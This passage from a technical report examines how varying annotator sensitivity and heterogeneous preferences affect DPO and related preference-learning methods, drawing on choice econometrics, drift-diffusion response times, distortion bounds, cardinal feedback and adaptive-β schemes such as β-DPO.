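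Theorem 4.1 gives the exact condition for a set of comparisons. The scores determine q and every compared reward gap unless we can assign a fixed number v to each response so that every offset is a difference between two of these numbers:

d_AB = v_A − v_B, and likewise for every other comparison.

Three responses show how this works. Let the true gaps be 2 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and therefore 3 between A and C, and let q = 2. If all three offsets are 1, the scores are

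s_AB = (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, s_BC = (1 − 1)/2 = 0, s_AC = (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

Now compute s_AB + s_BC − s_AC. The rewards cancel, because going from A to B and then from B to C covers the same gap as going directly from A to C. What remains is

−(d_AB + d_BC − d_AC)/q = −1/q.

The scores add up to −0.5, so q must be 2. Once we know q, each score gives its reward gap.

If the offset between A and C is 2 instead of 1, the scores become 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the same sum is zero for any q. The condition fails because the offsets are differences between v_A = 2, v_B = 1 and v_C = 0. A noise scale of 4 with gaps of 3, 1 and 4 would produce the same scores.

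The general proof follows the same idea. Suppose two sets of rewards, r and r′, give the same scores with noise scales q and aq, where a ≠ 1. Equating the scores gives

Δr′ = aΔr + (1 − a)d

for every comparison. Rearranging this shows that each offset is the difference between two values of (r′ − ar)/(1 − a), which is a number belonging to a single response. So an ambiguity in q implies that the numbers v exist. In the other direction, if such numbers exist, setting r′ = ar + (1 − a)v changes the noise scale without changing any score.

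The theorem doesn't always need three responses. Two scores for the same pair with different offsets are enough, since the reward gap cancels when we subtract one from the other:

s₁ − s₂ = (d₂ − d₁)/q.

Khorasani and colleagues checked how often their training data met the condition. After removing ties, HelpSteer3 had 36,299 comparisons over 22,756 prompts, and 22,112 of those prompts had only one distinct pair of responses. Just 12 prompts met the condition. Eleven had the same pair with different strengths, and one had a closed loop of comparisons like the one above. None of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 qualified. (These counts leave out one comparison in each dataset where both responses were identical.)

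We couldn't calculate q even for those 12 prompts, because the theorem requires known scores and a dataset contains only choices and strength labels. The authors acknowledge this and don't claim that the scale they fit is the true annotation noise. Their method shares information between prompts instead of estimating each one separately.

Strength labels might still help if people used them consistently. Suppose annotators choose the response they perceive as better and say "much better" whenever the perceived difference exceeds 1. About 88% of people would choose the first response on a prompt with a gap of 2 and q = 1, and also on a prompt with a gap of 4 and q = 2. But the share calling the first response much better would be σ((2 − 1)/1) ≈ 73% on the first prompt and σ((4 − 1)/2) ≈ 82% on the second. The labels would make it possible to distinguish the two explanations because the cutoff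 of 1 is the same for both prompts.

But if the cutoff can vary between prompts, it can account for the difference in scale, as Khorasani and colleagues note. HelpSteer3 gives some evidence that people use the labels differently. Wang and colleagues hired one company to annotate the general, science and code prompts and another for the multilingual ones. The first company's labels cluster around "better" in either direction, while the second's cluster near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people to judge differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The second explanation is less convincing because the code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, though code and translation-style tasks may differ in other ways.

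### The same problem in choice econometrics

Economists met this problem decades earlier when they studied how people choose between products or travel routes. Their models usually describe an option by its features and give each feature a weight. For language model responses, the features might be accuracy and brevity. One annotator might have weights of 2 and 1, another 4 and 2, and a third 1 and 2. The third has different tastes from the first. The second has the same relative tastes as the first but chooses more consistently, either because of less noise or because both features matter twice as much to them. Researchers can't tell from the choices which explanation is right.

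In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a method for comparing models fitted to two sets of choices. If two groups have the same tastes and differ only in noise, each weight in one model should equal the corresponding weight in the other multiplied by a single constant. An analyst can estimate this constant and test whether it accounts for the difference between the groups. If it does, the constant gives the groups' *relative* scale, assuming their underlying tastes are the same.

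Later work let both scale and taste weights vary from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2010) compared three kinds of model on ten sets of survey choices. One let each person's weights vary, usually following a normal distribution. Another multiplied all of a person's weights by a personal scale factor, and the third, which was new, did both. On two measures that penalise extra parameters, a model with a scale factor did best in all ten datasets. The scale factor explained a larger share of the variation for medical decisions and mobile phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues suggested that differences in scale between people may matter more when the options are complex, but called this hypothesis preliminary.

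Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argued that a better fit doesn't show that the model has found differences in scale. The model uses only the product of the scale factor and the weights. Multiplying two random quantities produces a more flexible distribution, which may be enough to improve the fit. A model with varying weights can also represent scale differences without a separate factor, as long as it allows the weights to be correlated. People with a high scale then have larger weights on everything.

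They demonstrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. When the weights followed normal distributions, adding a scale factor raised the log-likelihood by about 307, a very large improvement for one extra parameter. They then used lognormal distributions for both the weights and the scale factor. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so adding the factor no longer changed the shape of the distribution:

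| Model with lognormal weights | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Independent weights | −9,462.84 |
| Correlated weights | −9,326.70 |
| Independent weights and a personal scale factor | −9,326.45 |

The last two models fit equally well, apart from a small simulation error, so the data don't favour either one. In one model, people who care more about saving time also tend to care more about saving money, while in the other, people differ in how consistently they choose.

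In *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, William Greene and David Hensher modelled variation in scale and taste together and interpreted the results as two separate kinds of variation. Hess and Rose object to that interpretation and note that Fiebig and colleagues had accepted that greater flexibility might explain their own results. Hess and Rose seem to be right about identification, since the equivalence of their models follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the Danish data. They acknowledge that people may well differ in scale, but the fit of such a model can't show how much.

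Davis, Kragt and Burton (2020), in *Scale heterogeneity and its implications for discrete choice analysis*, used two choice experiments to show that the reported weights changed with arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale. A method that learns a distribution of sensitivities from preference data has the same problem. If it fits better than a fixed β, the reason could be real differences in sensitivity or just a more flexible model.

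Hess and Rose suggest tying scale to a measured characteristic of the person or task, adding a second source of evidence about scale, or using a model in which utility is not linear in the weights. Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, took the second approach, using measures of how engaged people were with a survey. All of these approaches still require assumptions. For example, engaged annotators may also have different tastes, and a model that links engagement only to scale will then attribute some of that difference to scale.

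### Comparing annotators with each other

Repeated choices reveal more about sensitivity when several people judge the same pairs. Suppose a careful annotator picks the better of two responses 88% of the time and a hurried annotator picks it 62% of the time. The log-odds of picking the better response are about 2 for the careful annotator and 0.5 for the hurried one. If both assign the same rewards to the responses, the careful annotator is about four times as sensitive, whatever the size of the reward gap.

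A second pair can test the assumption of shared rewards. If the careful annotator's log-odds on that pair are 1, the hurried annotator's should be 0.25, which means choosing the better response 56% of the time. If the hurried annotator usually picks the other response, the two people must differ in taste and not only in sensitivity. This test applies Swait and Louviere's reasoning to individuals, but it takes a lot of data. Measuring a single probability near 0.88 with a standard error of 0.05 needs about 40 independent choices, and nobody can judge the same pair 40 times without remembering it. Researchers therefore have to combine evidence from many pairs, which makes the result depend more heavily on the model they use for the rewards.

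If annotators share the same rewards, comparing their choices can show which of them are more sensitive, but not whether a prompt lowers everyone's sensitivity. A badly worded prompt that halves everyone's sensitivity also halves everyone's log-odds, exactly as a reward gap half the size would. In both cases, the ratio between the two annotators stays at four.

A model can go further by assuming a particular form for rewards and sensitivity. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They let sensitivity depend on information x about the annotator or context:

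λ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x).

Here ψ₀ and ψ are known functions, and γ is a set of learned weights. The fixed part, ψ₀, sets the units, so it must not be zero everywhere. Without it, doubling γ and halving all the reward weights would leave every choice probability the same. If ψ₀ is 1, for example, the learned part describes how far an annotator's sensitivity is from 1.

The weak point is the assumption that all annotators share one reward function. Suppose older annotators prefer shorter answers, while most choices in the dataset favor longer ones. Their choices will match the shared reward less often, so their estimated λ may be low even if they are perfectly consistent. Liu, Lu and Sun also allow λ to be negative for annotators who tend to choose the worse response, but these annotators could equally have the opposite taste.

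The same approach could let λ depend on features of the prompt. If the reward model is simple enough, it can't reproduce a separate scale for every prompt, and the assumed form determines how much of the variation is treated as noise. DPO constrains the reward less, because its implicit reward can represent almost any reward function, including one whose gaps are larger on some prompts than on others. A flexible enough model could absorb the prompt's scale into its rewards and fit the choices equally well.

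### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychology experiments that found this pattern. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength but cautions that the relationship is complicated.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. A person collects noisy evidence about the two options, and a running total drifts towards the better one at a rate v, which represents the difference in utility. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary, either b or −b. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the fact that the probability of choosing the better option is then

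σ(2bv).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with v as the reward gap and 2b as the sensitivity. A cautious person sets a higher boundary, takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. The choices depend only on the product bv, so they can't separate a cautious person from a large gap. The average decision time, however, is (b/v) · tanh(bv), which responds to the two quantities in opposite ways:

| Drift v | Boundary b | Chooses the better option | Average time |
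|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The units of time are arbitrary. Both people choose equally well, but the second takes four times as long, which indicates a smaller gap and a higher boundary.

Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate a group's average preference when each anonymous person may have made only one choice. They estimate the boundary from the fastest responses and use it to convert each choice and response time into an estimate of v. As the dataset grows, the average of these estimates approaches the true average, even though people have different tastes.

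But the method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and therefore the same sensitivity, which the paper describes as "tantamount to assuming a common temperature in Bradley–Terry". It recovers differences in reward gaps under that shared sensitivity, and doesn't measure how sensitivity varies between annotators. The paper lists varying boundaries as future work and discusses possible adjustments. Several timed choices from each known annotator should be enough to estimate a separate boundary for each person.

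The drift-diffusion model fixes the size of the random fluctuations in the evidence at 1. If a confusing prompt makes the evidence twice as noisy, the model keeps the noise at 1 and reproduces the same choices and response times by halving both v and b. We can therefore use response times to separate caution from the strength of the evidence, but not to determine whether the evidence is weak because the responses are close in quality or because the prompt makes them hard to judge. If we knew that a person kept the same boundary across prompts, though, an apparent change in b would point to a change in noise.

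The test on real data was also less demanding than the theory. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. They compared the estimated weights on money and delay with an average of weights fitted separately to each person. Their method scored about 0.998 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and a model that used only the choices scored 0.993 to 0.994. This measure compares only the direction of the weights, so the test didn't check whether response times had recovered their scale.

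Comparing two long responses also differs from choosing between two amounts of money because much of the recorded time would go on reading, which depends on the length of the responses and the annotator's reading speed. The authors describe an adjustment for time spent on things other than deciding, but nobody can yet apply it to the main preference datasets because they don't record response times.

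## What a fixed β learns when sensitivity varies

Suppose a dataset contains a confusing prompt, where annotators' sensitivity is 0.5, and a clear prompt, where it is 2. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 on both prompts, DPO fits log-ratio margins of 5 and 20, respectively. A developer who intends a KL penalty of 0.1 wants a margin of 10 on both. A margin of h multiplies the odds of the better response by e^h compared with the reference model. DPO therefore increases these odds by a factor of about 150 on the confusing prompt and 500 million on the clear one, while the developer wanted a factor of about 22,000 on both.

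Retuning β doesn't help much. With β = 0.05 the margins are 10 and 40, and with β = 0.2 they are 2.5 and 10. The second margin is four times the first at any β, so the model moves further from the reference wherever annotators were more consistent.

Whether this is an error depends on why they were more consistent. It is an error if only the noise differs between the prompts. If instead λ is 1 on both prompts and the reward gaps are 0.5 and 2, the choices are the same, but margins of 5 and 20 are correct. A method that evened out the two margins would fix the error in the first case but introduce one in the second.

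The opposite error is possible too. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. If 99% of annotators choose the better response in each case, DPO with β = 0.1 fits a margin of about 46 for both, although the second improvement matters far more. In this report's terms, the spelling pair has a small reward gap and a very high sensitivity.

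This matters more when a model can't fit every pair. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start, so training was improving some examples at the expense of others. With a fixed β, the first update weights the spelling pair and the medical pair equally.

### Pooling people who share the same rewards

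Annotators judging the same pair can also differ in sensitivity. Suppose they all agree on the rewards, but half have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 4. Standard DPO pools their choices, so it fits the average of the two choice probabilities. In the table, the effective sensitivity is the λ that would give the pooled percentage if all annotators shared it.

| Reward gap | Choose the better response, λ = 0.5 | Choose the better response, λ = 4 | Pooled | Effective sensitivity |
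|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 60% | 56% | 2.23 |
| 1 | 62% | 98% | 80% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 82% | over 99.9% | 91% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.57 |

For tiny gaps, the effective sensitivity is close to the mean, 2.25. Once the sensitive half is almost unanimous, a larger gap can only change the choices of the other half, and the effective sensitivity falls towards 0.5. A logistic curve would have the same sensitivity in every row, so the pooled curve isn't logistic, even though each annotator's curve is.

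With β = 0.1, DPO fits a margin of 14 for the gap of 1 and 23 for the gap of 3. The second gap is three times the first, but its margin is less than two thirds larger. If the developer raises β to 0.14 to get the intended margin of 10 for the smaller gap, the margin for the larger gap is 16 instead of 30. Pooling therefore makes the margins for large improvements too small relative to those for small ones, and no single β corrects both.

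With three responses, a single set of rewards may not fit all the pooled choices. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. The pooled log-odds are 1.40 for A over B, 1.40 for B over C and 1.86 for A over C. DPO's margin for each pair is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so the margin for A over C must equal the sum of the other two. A model that fits the first two comparisons therefore predicts log-odds of 2.80 for the third, or 94%, while the pooled figure is 87%. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts 76%, 76% and 91%, compared with pooled rates of 80%, 80% and 87%.

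*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) calls the loss from such contradictions the agreement cost and extends its analysis to DPO. In its example, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. A cycle like this requires annotators to differ in taste. If they differ only in sensitivity, they all rank the responses in the same order, and with enough data DPO recovers that order.

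### Frequent weak preferences and rare strong ones

Now let people disagree about which response is better, and give everyone λ = 1, as DPO assumes. For one pair, 60% of annotators favour response A by 2 and 40% favour B by 6. The probability that a random annotator chooses A is

0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−6) ≈ 0.53.

The average reward gap is 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 6 = −1.2, which favours B. With β = 0.1, DPO fits a margin of about 1.2 towards A, but the model that maximises average reward with a KL penalty of 0.1 has a margin of 12 towards B.

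Imai and colleagues argue that, under a fixed sensitivity, weak preferences that occur often can outweigh strong ones that occur rarely. The example bears them out, but the fixed sensitivity isn't the cause, because here everyone really does have the same one. The trouble comes from pooling choices through a curve that flattens out. An annotator with a gap of 6 picks the favoured response 99.8% of the time and one with a gap of 2 picks it 88% of the time, so tripling the strength adds little. Changing β only rescales the fitted margin and can't change its sign. (Imai and colleagues also say that frequent comparisons dominate the training gradient. That is true of any loss averaged over examples.)

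The claim doesn't hold for every weak majority. Keep the minority's gap at 6 and vary the majority's. The average reward favours B whenever the majority's gap is below 4. When it is below about 1.6, most choices favour B as well, and DPO gets the direction right. It goes wrong only between 1.6 and 4, and this range depends on how sensitive people are:

| Everyone's sensitivity | Share choosing A when the majority's gap is 2 | Majority gaps for which DPO favours A against the average |
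|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 3.6 to 4 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.6 to 4 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.4 to 4 |

Very sensitive annotators always choose the response they prefer, so the pooled percentage measures only how many annotators prefer each response. Noisy annotators often choose the other response when their preference is weak, so the pooled percentage also depends on how strong their preferences are.

### Comparing strength between people

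This assumes that the minority's 6 and the majority's 2 are on the same scale. If the minority instead favours B by only 2 but has a sensitivity of 3, every choice probability stays the same. The average reward gap is then 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 2 = 0.4 in favour of A, so DPO picked the right response.

Choices don't show how large one person's rewards are relative to another's. A researcher can put them on a common scale by setting everyone's sensitivity to 1, which measures each person's rewards in units of that person's own noise. A hurried annotator with λ = 0.5 then counts as caring a quarter as much as a careful one with λ = 2, which is hard to defend if the only difference is that one of them was hurried. Anyone who rejects comparisons of rewards between people can treat the 53% as a vote share, which makes A a reasonable winner.

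Even with comparable rewards, the average isn't the only possible goal. Halpern and colleagues describe one response that gives everybody a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but the first scores higher under a rule that multiplies people's utilities.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue for averaging rewards across people. They divide the population into types with different reward functions and look for a rule that merges these into one score and ranks the responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. They prove that only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, can do this. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type fails, for example, because adding 10 to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices but can change which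 type is worst off. Weighting people equally then seems natural, though Shirali and colleagues say that the choice is ultimately a social and policy question.

Their proof relies on a known link between rewards and choices, which in the Bradley–Terry case means a sensitivity of 1 for every type. If sensitivities were unknown too, tripling one type's rewards and dividing its sensitivity by three would also leave its choices unchanged. But this could change the ranking by average reward, and the average would then fail the same test. Their result supports averaging for people who differ in taste but gives little guidance when they may also differ in sensitivity.

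### What DPO maximises instead

With many comparisons, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, as Shirali and colleagues show by adapting an earlier result on RLHF. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. (The ranking is by how much DPO raises each response's probability relative to the reference model.) When everyone has the same rewards, this gives the same order as the rewards. With different tastes it may not, and Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types:

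| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the dataset samples all three equally, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2 when λ = 1. When λ = 0.5, it ranks response 2 first, in agreement with the average, so noisier choices again give a better result. The order also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. If responses 1 and 2 appear equally often, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% makes DPO favor response 1 instead of response 2. Collecting more data won't prevent this.

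To see how often this might happen, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group favoured each answer. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer on 136. They calculated the comparisons from the estimated rewards, so the results are evidence more about the spread of opinion than about language model training.

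### Correcting DPO for variation between annotators

Let Δr_u be the reward gap for a person of type u, m its average over people and V its variance. DPO in effect replaces the pooled choice probability, the average of σ(Δr_u), with σ(m). Shirali and colleagues add the next term of a Taylor expansion that doesn't vanish:

average of σ(Δr_u) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V.

The second derivative σ″ is negative when m is positive and positive when m is negative, so variation between people pulls the pooled probability towards one half. If all gaps in the 60/40 example are divided by four, the majority favours A by 0.5 and the minority favours B by 1.5. The true probability of choosing A is then 44.6%, compared with 42.6% from the uncorrected formula and 44.3% from the corrected one. With the original gaps of 2 and 6, the variance is 15.4, and the corrected formula gives 97% when the true figure is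 53%. The correction works for moderate disagreement but fails when people's preferences are strong and opposed, which is when it is most needed.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss, can't recover V from anonymous comparisons. But knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough. If people differ a lot, one person's answers to the same or similar questions agree more often than two strangers' answers do, and a model of these joint answers can be used to estimate V. In a small synthetic test with three types, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than its theoretical value brought the result even closer to the best policy.

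An exact method exists, but it needs much more information, because one person of each type must label every pair. The probability that all of them choose A is the product of the σ(Δr_u), and the probability that all choose B is the product of the σ(−Δr_u). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the ratio of the first to the second is e raised to the sum of the gaps. Among the unanimous pairs, the log-odds of A are therefore the number of types times the average gap. Shirali and colleagues run DPO on only those pairs, with β multiplied by the number of types, and prove that this finds the best policy for the average reward as the data grow.

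This method can be very wasteful. Representing the 60/40 population takes five annotators, three who favour A by 2 and two who favour B by 6. All five agree on only about one labelling in 590, and the method discards the rest. When they do agree, they choose B, which has the higher average reward, 99.8% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues study direct losses, which depend on the prompt and responses only through the trained and reference models. They prove that, with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, every consistent loss of this kind must discard the pairs on which people disagree. To use all the data, a developer has to accept an approximation or give up direct training. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the dataset before running DPO.

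They also tested the unanimous-pairs method on Llama-3-8B, using a public dialogue dataset that they relabelled with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs with DPO and 71.7% with the unanimous-pairs method. But they resampled the three labels for each pair until all three agreed, so the experiment shows the benefit of unanimous labels but not the effect of discarding the other pairs.

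### Choosing among three responses

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) ask whether anonymous choices can at least reveal the distribution of preferences in a population. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that each person has a different vector of weights, w. For any w, if half the people have weights w and half have −w, they split evenly on every pair of responses. If each person gives only one label, a population with strong opposing views therefore makes the same pairwise choices as one that is indifferent to everything, however many people take part.

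Adding a third response distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose three responses score −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, and half the population gives that feature a weight of 3 while the other half gives it −3. Each half nearly always picks the response at the end it favors, so only about 5% of choices go to the middle response. Indifferent people would pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem to show that one choice from three responses per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, provided that the features vary enough and are independent of people's weights, and that extreme weights aren't too common.

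According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can also be enough under some structural conditions. Annotator identifiers are therefore valuable even without three-way choices.

Neither kind of data solves the problem of scale, because neither can distinguish people who care more from people who choose more carefully. For example, three-way choices can show that the population contains people with weights of 1 and people with weights of 4, but either explanation could account for the higher weights.

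Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each user gave one label. The EM-DPO algorithm then alternated between estimating each user's type and training a separate model for each type.

| Training method | Accuracy, type 1 | Accuracy, type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Accuracy, type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
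| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped the two opposed types and slightly hurt the remaining type. At least for types 1 and 2, all the results were far worse when the types were unknown than when they were known. Even when infinite data would identify a distribution, it can still be hard to learn from one label per person.

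### How much average reward pooling can lose

If the best response on average is impossible to identify, the next thing to know is how bad the chosen one could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same sensitivity λ (which they write as β). When each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

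D(λ) = (λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)).

This is 1.08 for λ = 1, 2.5 for λ = 5 and 5.0 for λ = 10. The proof uses an extreme case in which a few people have a strong preference and most people have a weak opposing one. In an example with λ = 5, 9% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 91% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.04. The two groups' preferences balance, so every comparison splits evenly and the data don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response.

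DPO does worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its worst-case distortion is at least about λ for large λ, roughly twice the unavoidable amount. With a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which nearly all comparisons involve C. A tiny minority loves B, while the majority loves C and mildly likes A. Because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher fitted reward than A. If the reference model hardly ever produces C, the constraint mostly limits the trained model to A and B, and it puts nearly all its probability on B, even though almost nobody wants B.

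An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), achieves the limit D(λ) with or without the KL constraint. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the constraint allows, and it does this without fitting a reward. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once, if the system knows which groups a user belongs to and can respond differently to each. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL constraint permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

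In their bound, D(λ) approaches 1 as λ falls, but the error from limited data is divided by λ, so noisier, less sensitive annotators have to provide more comparisons for the same guarantee.

These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under their method. Both papers assume a common λ. The lower limit still applies if sensitivity is allowed to vary, since equal sensitivity is a special case, but the guarantees for NLHF may not.

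### Asking annotators how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should collect cardinal feedback, meaning numbers that express how much better one response is than another. They consider two models that differ on two prompts, where each model is better on one prompt. Two developers could agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then give identical labels but want different models, so no algorithm that uses only the labels can always choose correctly.

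To measure the strength of preferences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 answers. The labelers reported that giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. One pair with a high value, 6.34, consisted of a proper list of data structures and a response that read only "#NAME?". A pair with a value of 0.13 consisted of two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family".

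Their method, Cardinal DPO (CDPO), minimises

(βh − w)²,

where w is the stated value. This gives every pair a finite target margin of w/β. With β = 0.1, the targets for those two pairs would be about 63 and 1.3. If w were the same for every pair, the loss would be a rescaled version of IPO.

In the first experiment, labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. CDPO selected a model the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. This is the most direct evidence, because labelers compared whole models and not just responses.

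Whitfill and Slocum then used CDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the payment data. On held-out pairs, it gave the preferred response 51.6% of the time, about the same as DPO's 51.1%. When they weighted the pairs by stated value, CDPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. CDPO did worse on style, with 55.6% against 66.7%, which fits the idea that it concentrates on larger improvements. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for DPO. These comparisons change both the data and the loss, so some of the difference could come from the squared error. Training IPO on the same pairs would have helped to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

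The paper treats the task as learning one developer's preferences, and it divides each labeler's dollar amounts by that person's standard deviation to put everyone on one scale. This makes sense if the labelers are all estimating what the developer wants. If the goal is the average reward across people, dividing this way assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. Someone who cares a great deal about most comparisons would then have no more influence than someone who hardly cares about any. Leaving the amounts in dollars would give more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

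## Adjusting β from the model's own signals

Several methods try to find a suitable β for each pair using quantities that require no new labels. These include the log-ratio margin h, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the scores of a reward model fitted to the same choices.

If a signal from the model tracked annotators' sensitivity λ, each pair's coefficient should be λb, which is larger where annotators choose more consistently. But some methods raise the coefficient on clear pairs and others lower it.

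### β-DPO

The idea behind β-DPO came from a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues on HH, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant. They called its pairs of replies "low gap" because the rejected reply is usually not much worse than the chosen one. To make "high gap" pairs, they kept the chosen replies and replaced the rejected ones with text from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They trained Pythia models on each set with several values of β. On the low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap pairs, a larger β tended to help.

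They concluded that similar responses need a small β and dissimilar ones a large β. But besides changing the gap, the swap brought in rejected replies from a model much like the ones in training, so DPO was now lowering the probability of text that these models might write themselves. Nobody judged the new pairs either. The experiment shows that the best β depends on the dataset, but the size of the gap may not be the reason.

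β-DPO measures the gap by M = β₀h, where β₀ is a base value, usually 0.1. The simplest version of the rule gives pair i the coefficient

β_i = β₀[1 + α(M_i − M₀)].

Here M₀ is a running average of M over recent batches, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. This version trained badly, so β-DPO replaces M_i with the average of M over the batch and gives every pair in the batch the same β. It also filters each batch, keeping 80% of the pairs. The chance of keeping a pair follows a bell curve centred on M₀, so the filter tends to drop pairs with unusually high or low margins.

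Averaging over the batch removes most of the adjustment. If M has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, its average over 51 pairs (80% of a batch of 64) has a standard deviation of 0.14. With α = 0.6, β then typically moves by only about 8%. A clear pair and an ambiguous pair in the same batch still get the same β, as they do in ordinary DPO.

Win rates on HH for the smallest and largest models show what each part contributed:

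| Training method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Batch rule only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filter only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

The per-pair rule did much worse than the batch rule. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 29% with DPO, 17% with the per-pair rule and 35% with the batch rule. Wu and colleagues blame outliers, whose coefficients become extreme. Noise in the model's own margins can't be the whole explanation, because the per-pair rule also did worse than a fixed β when it used scores from a separate reward model. In that test, which added the rules to SimPO, the length-controlled win rate was 53.7% with a fixed β, 49.1% with the per-pair rule and 54.9% with the batch rule.

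Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that the formula can also make β negative, which would train the model towards the rejected response. With α = 0.6, this happens when M is more than 1.67 below M₀. The original code may prevent a negative β. Wu and colleagues also tried a constant M₀ of 10 and report a win rate of 56.75%, even though the formula then makes β negative at the start of training whenever α is above 0.1.

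### Adaptive preference scaling

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, adjust the coefficient in the opposite direction to make the model learn larger reward differences where the preference is clear. They derive their loss from robust optimisation, which minimises the worst case over a range of possibilities.

Let z be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The derivation puts a weight p on the penalty −z and the remaining weight, 1 − p, on zero, and takes the worst case over p:

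maximise −pz − τ₀ · KL(p), with KL(p) ≤ ρ₀.

KL(p) measures how far p is from an even split, and τ₀ and ρ₀ are settings. A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit on KL(p) into a second penalty, and the two penalties combine into one with a coefficient τ of at least τ₀. For a given τ, the worst p is σ(−z/τ). Substituting this back and dropping a constant gives the loss for the pair:

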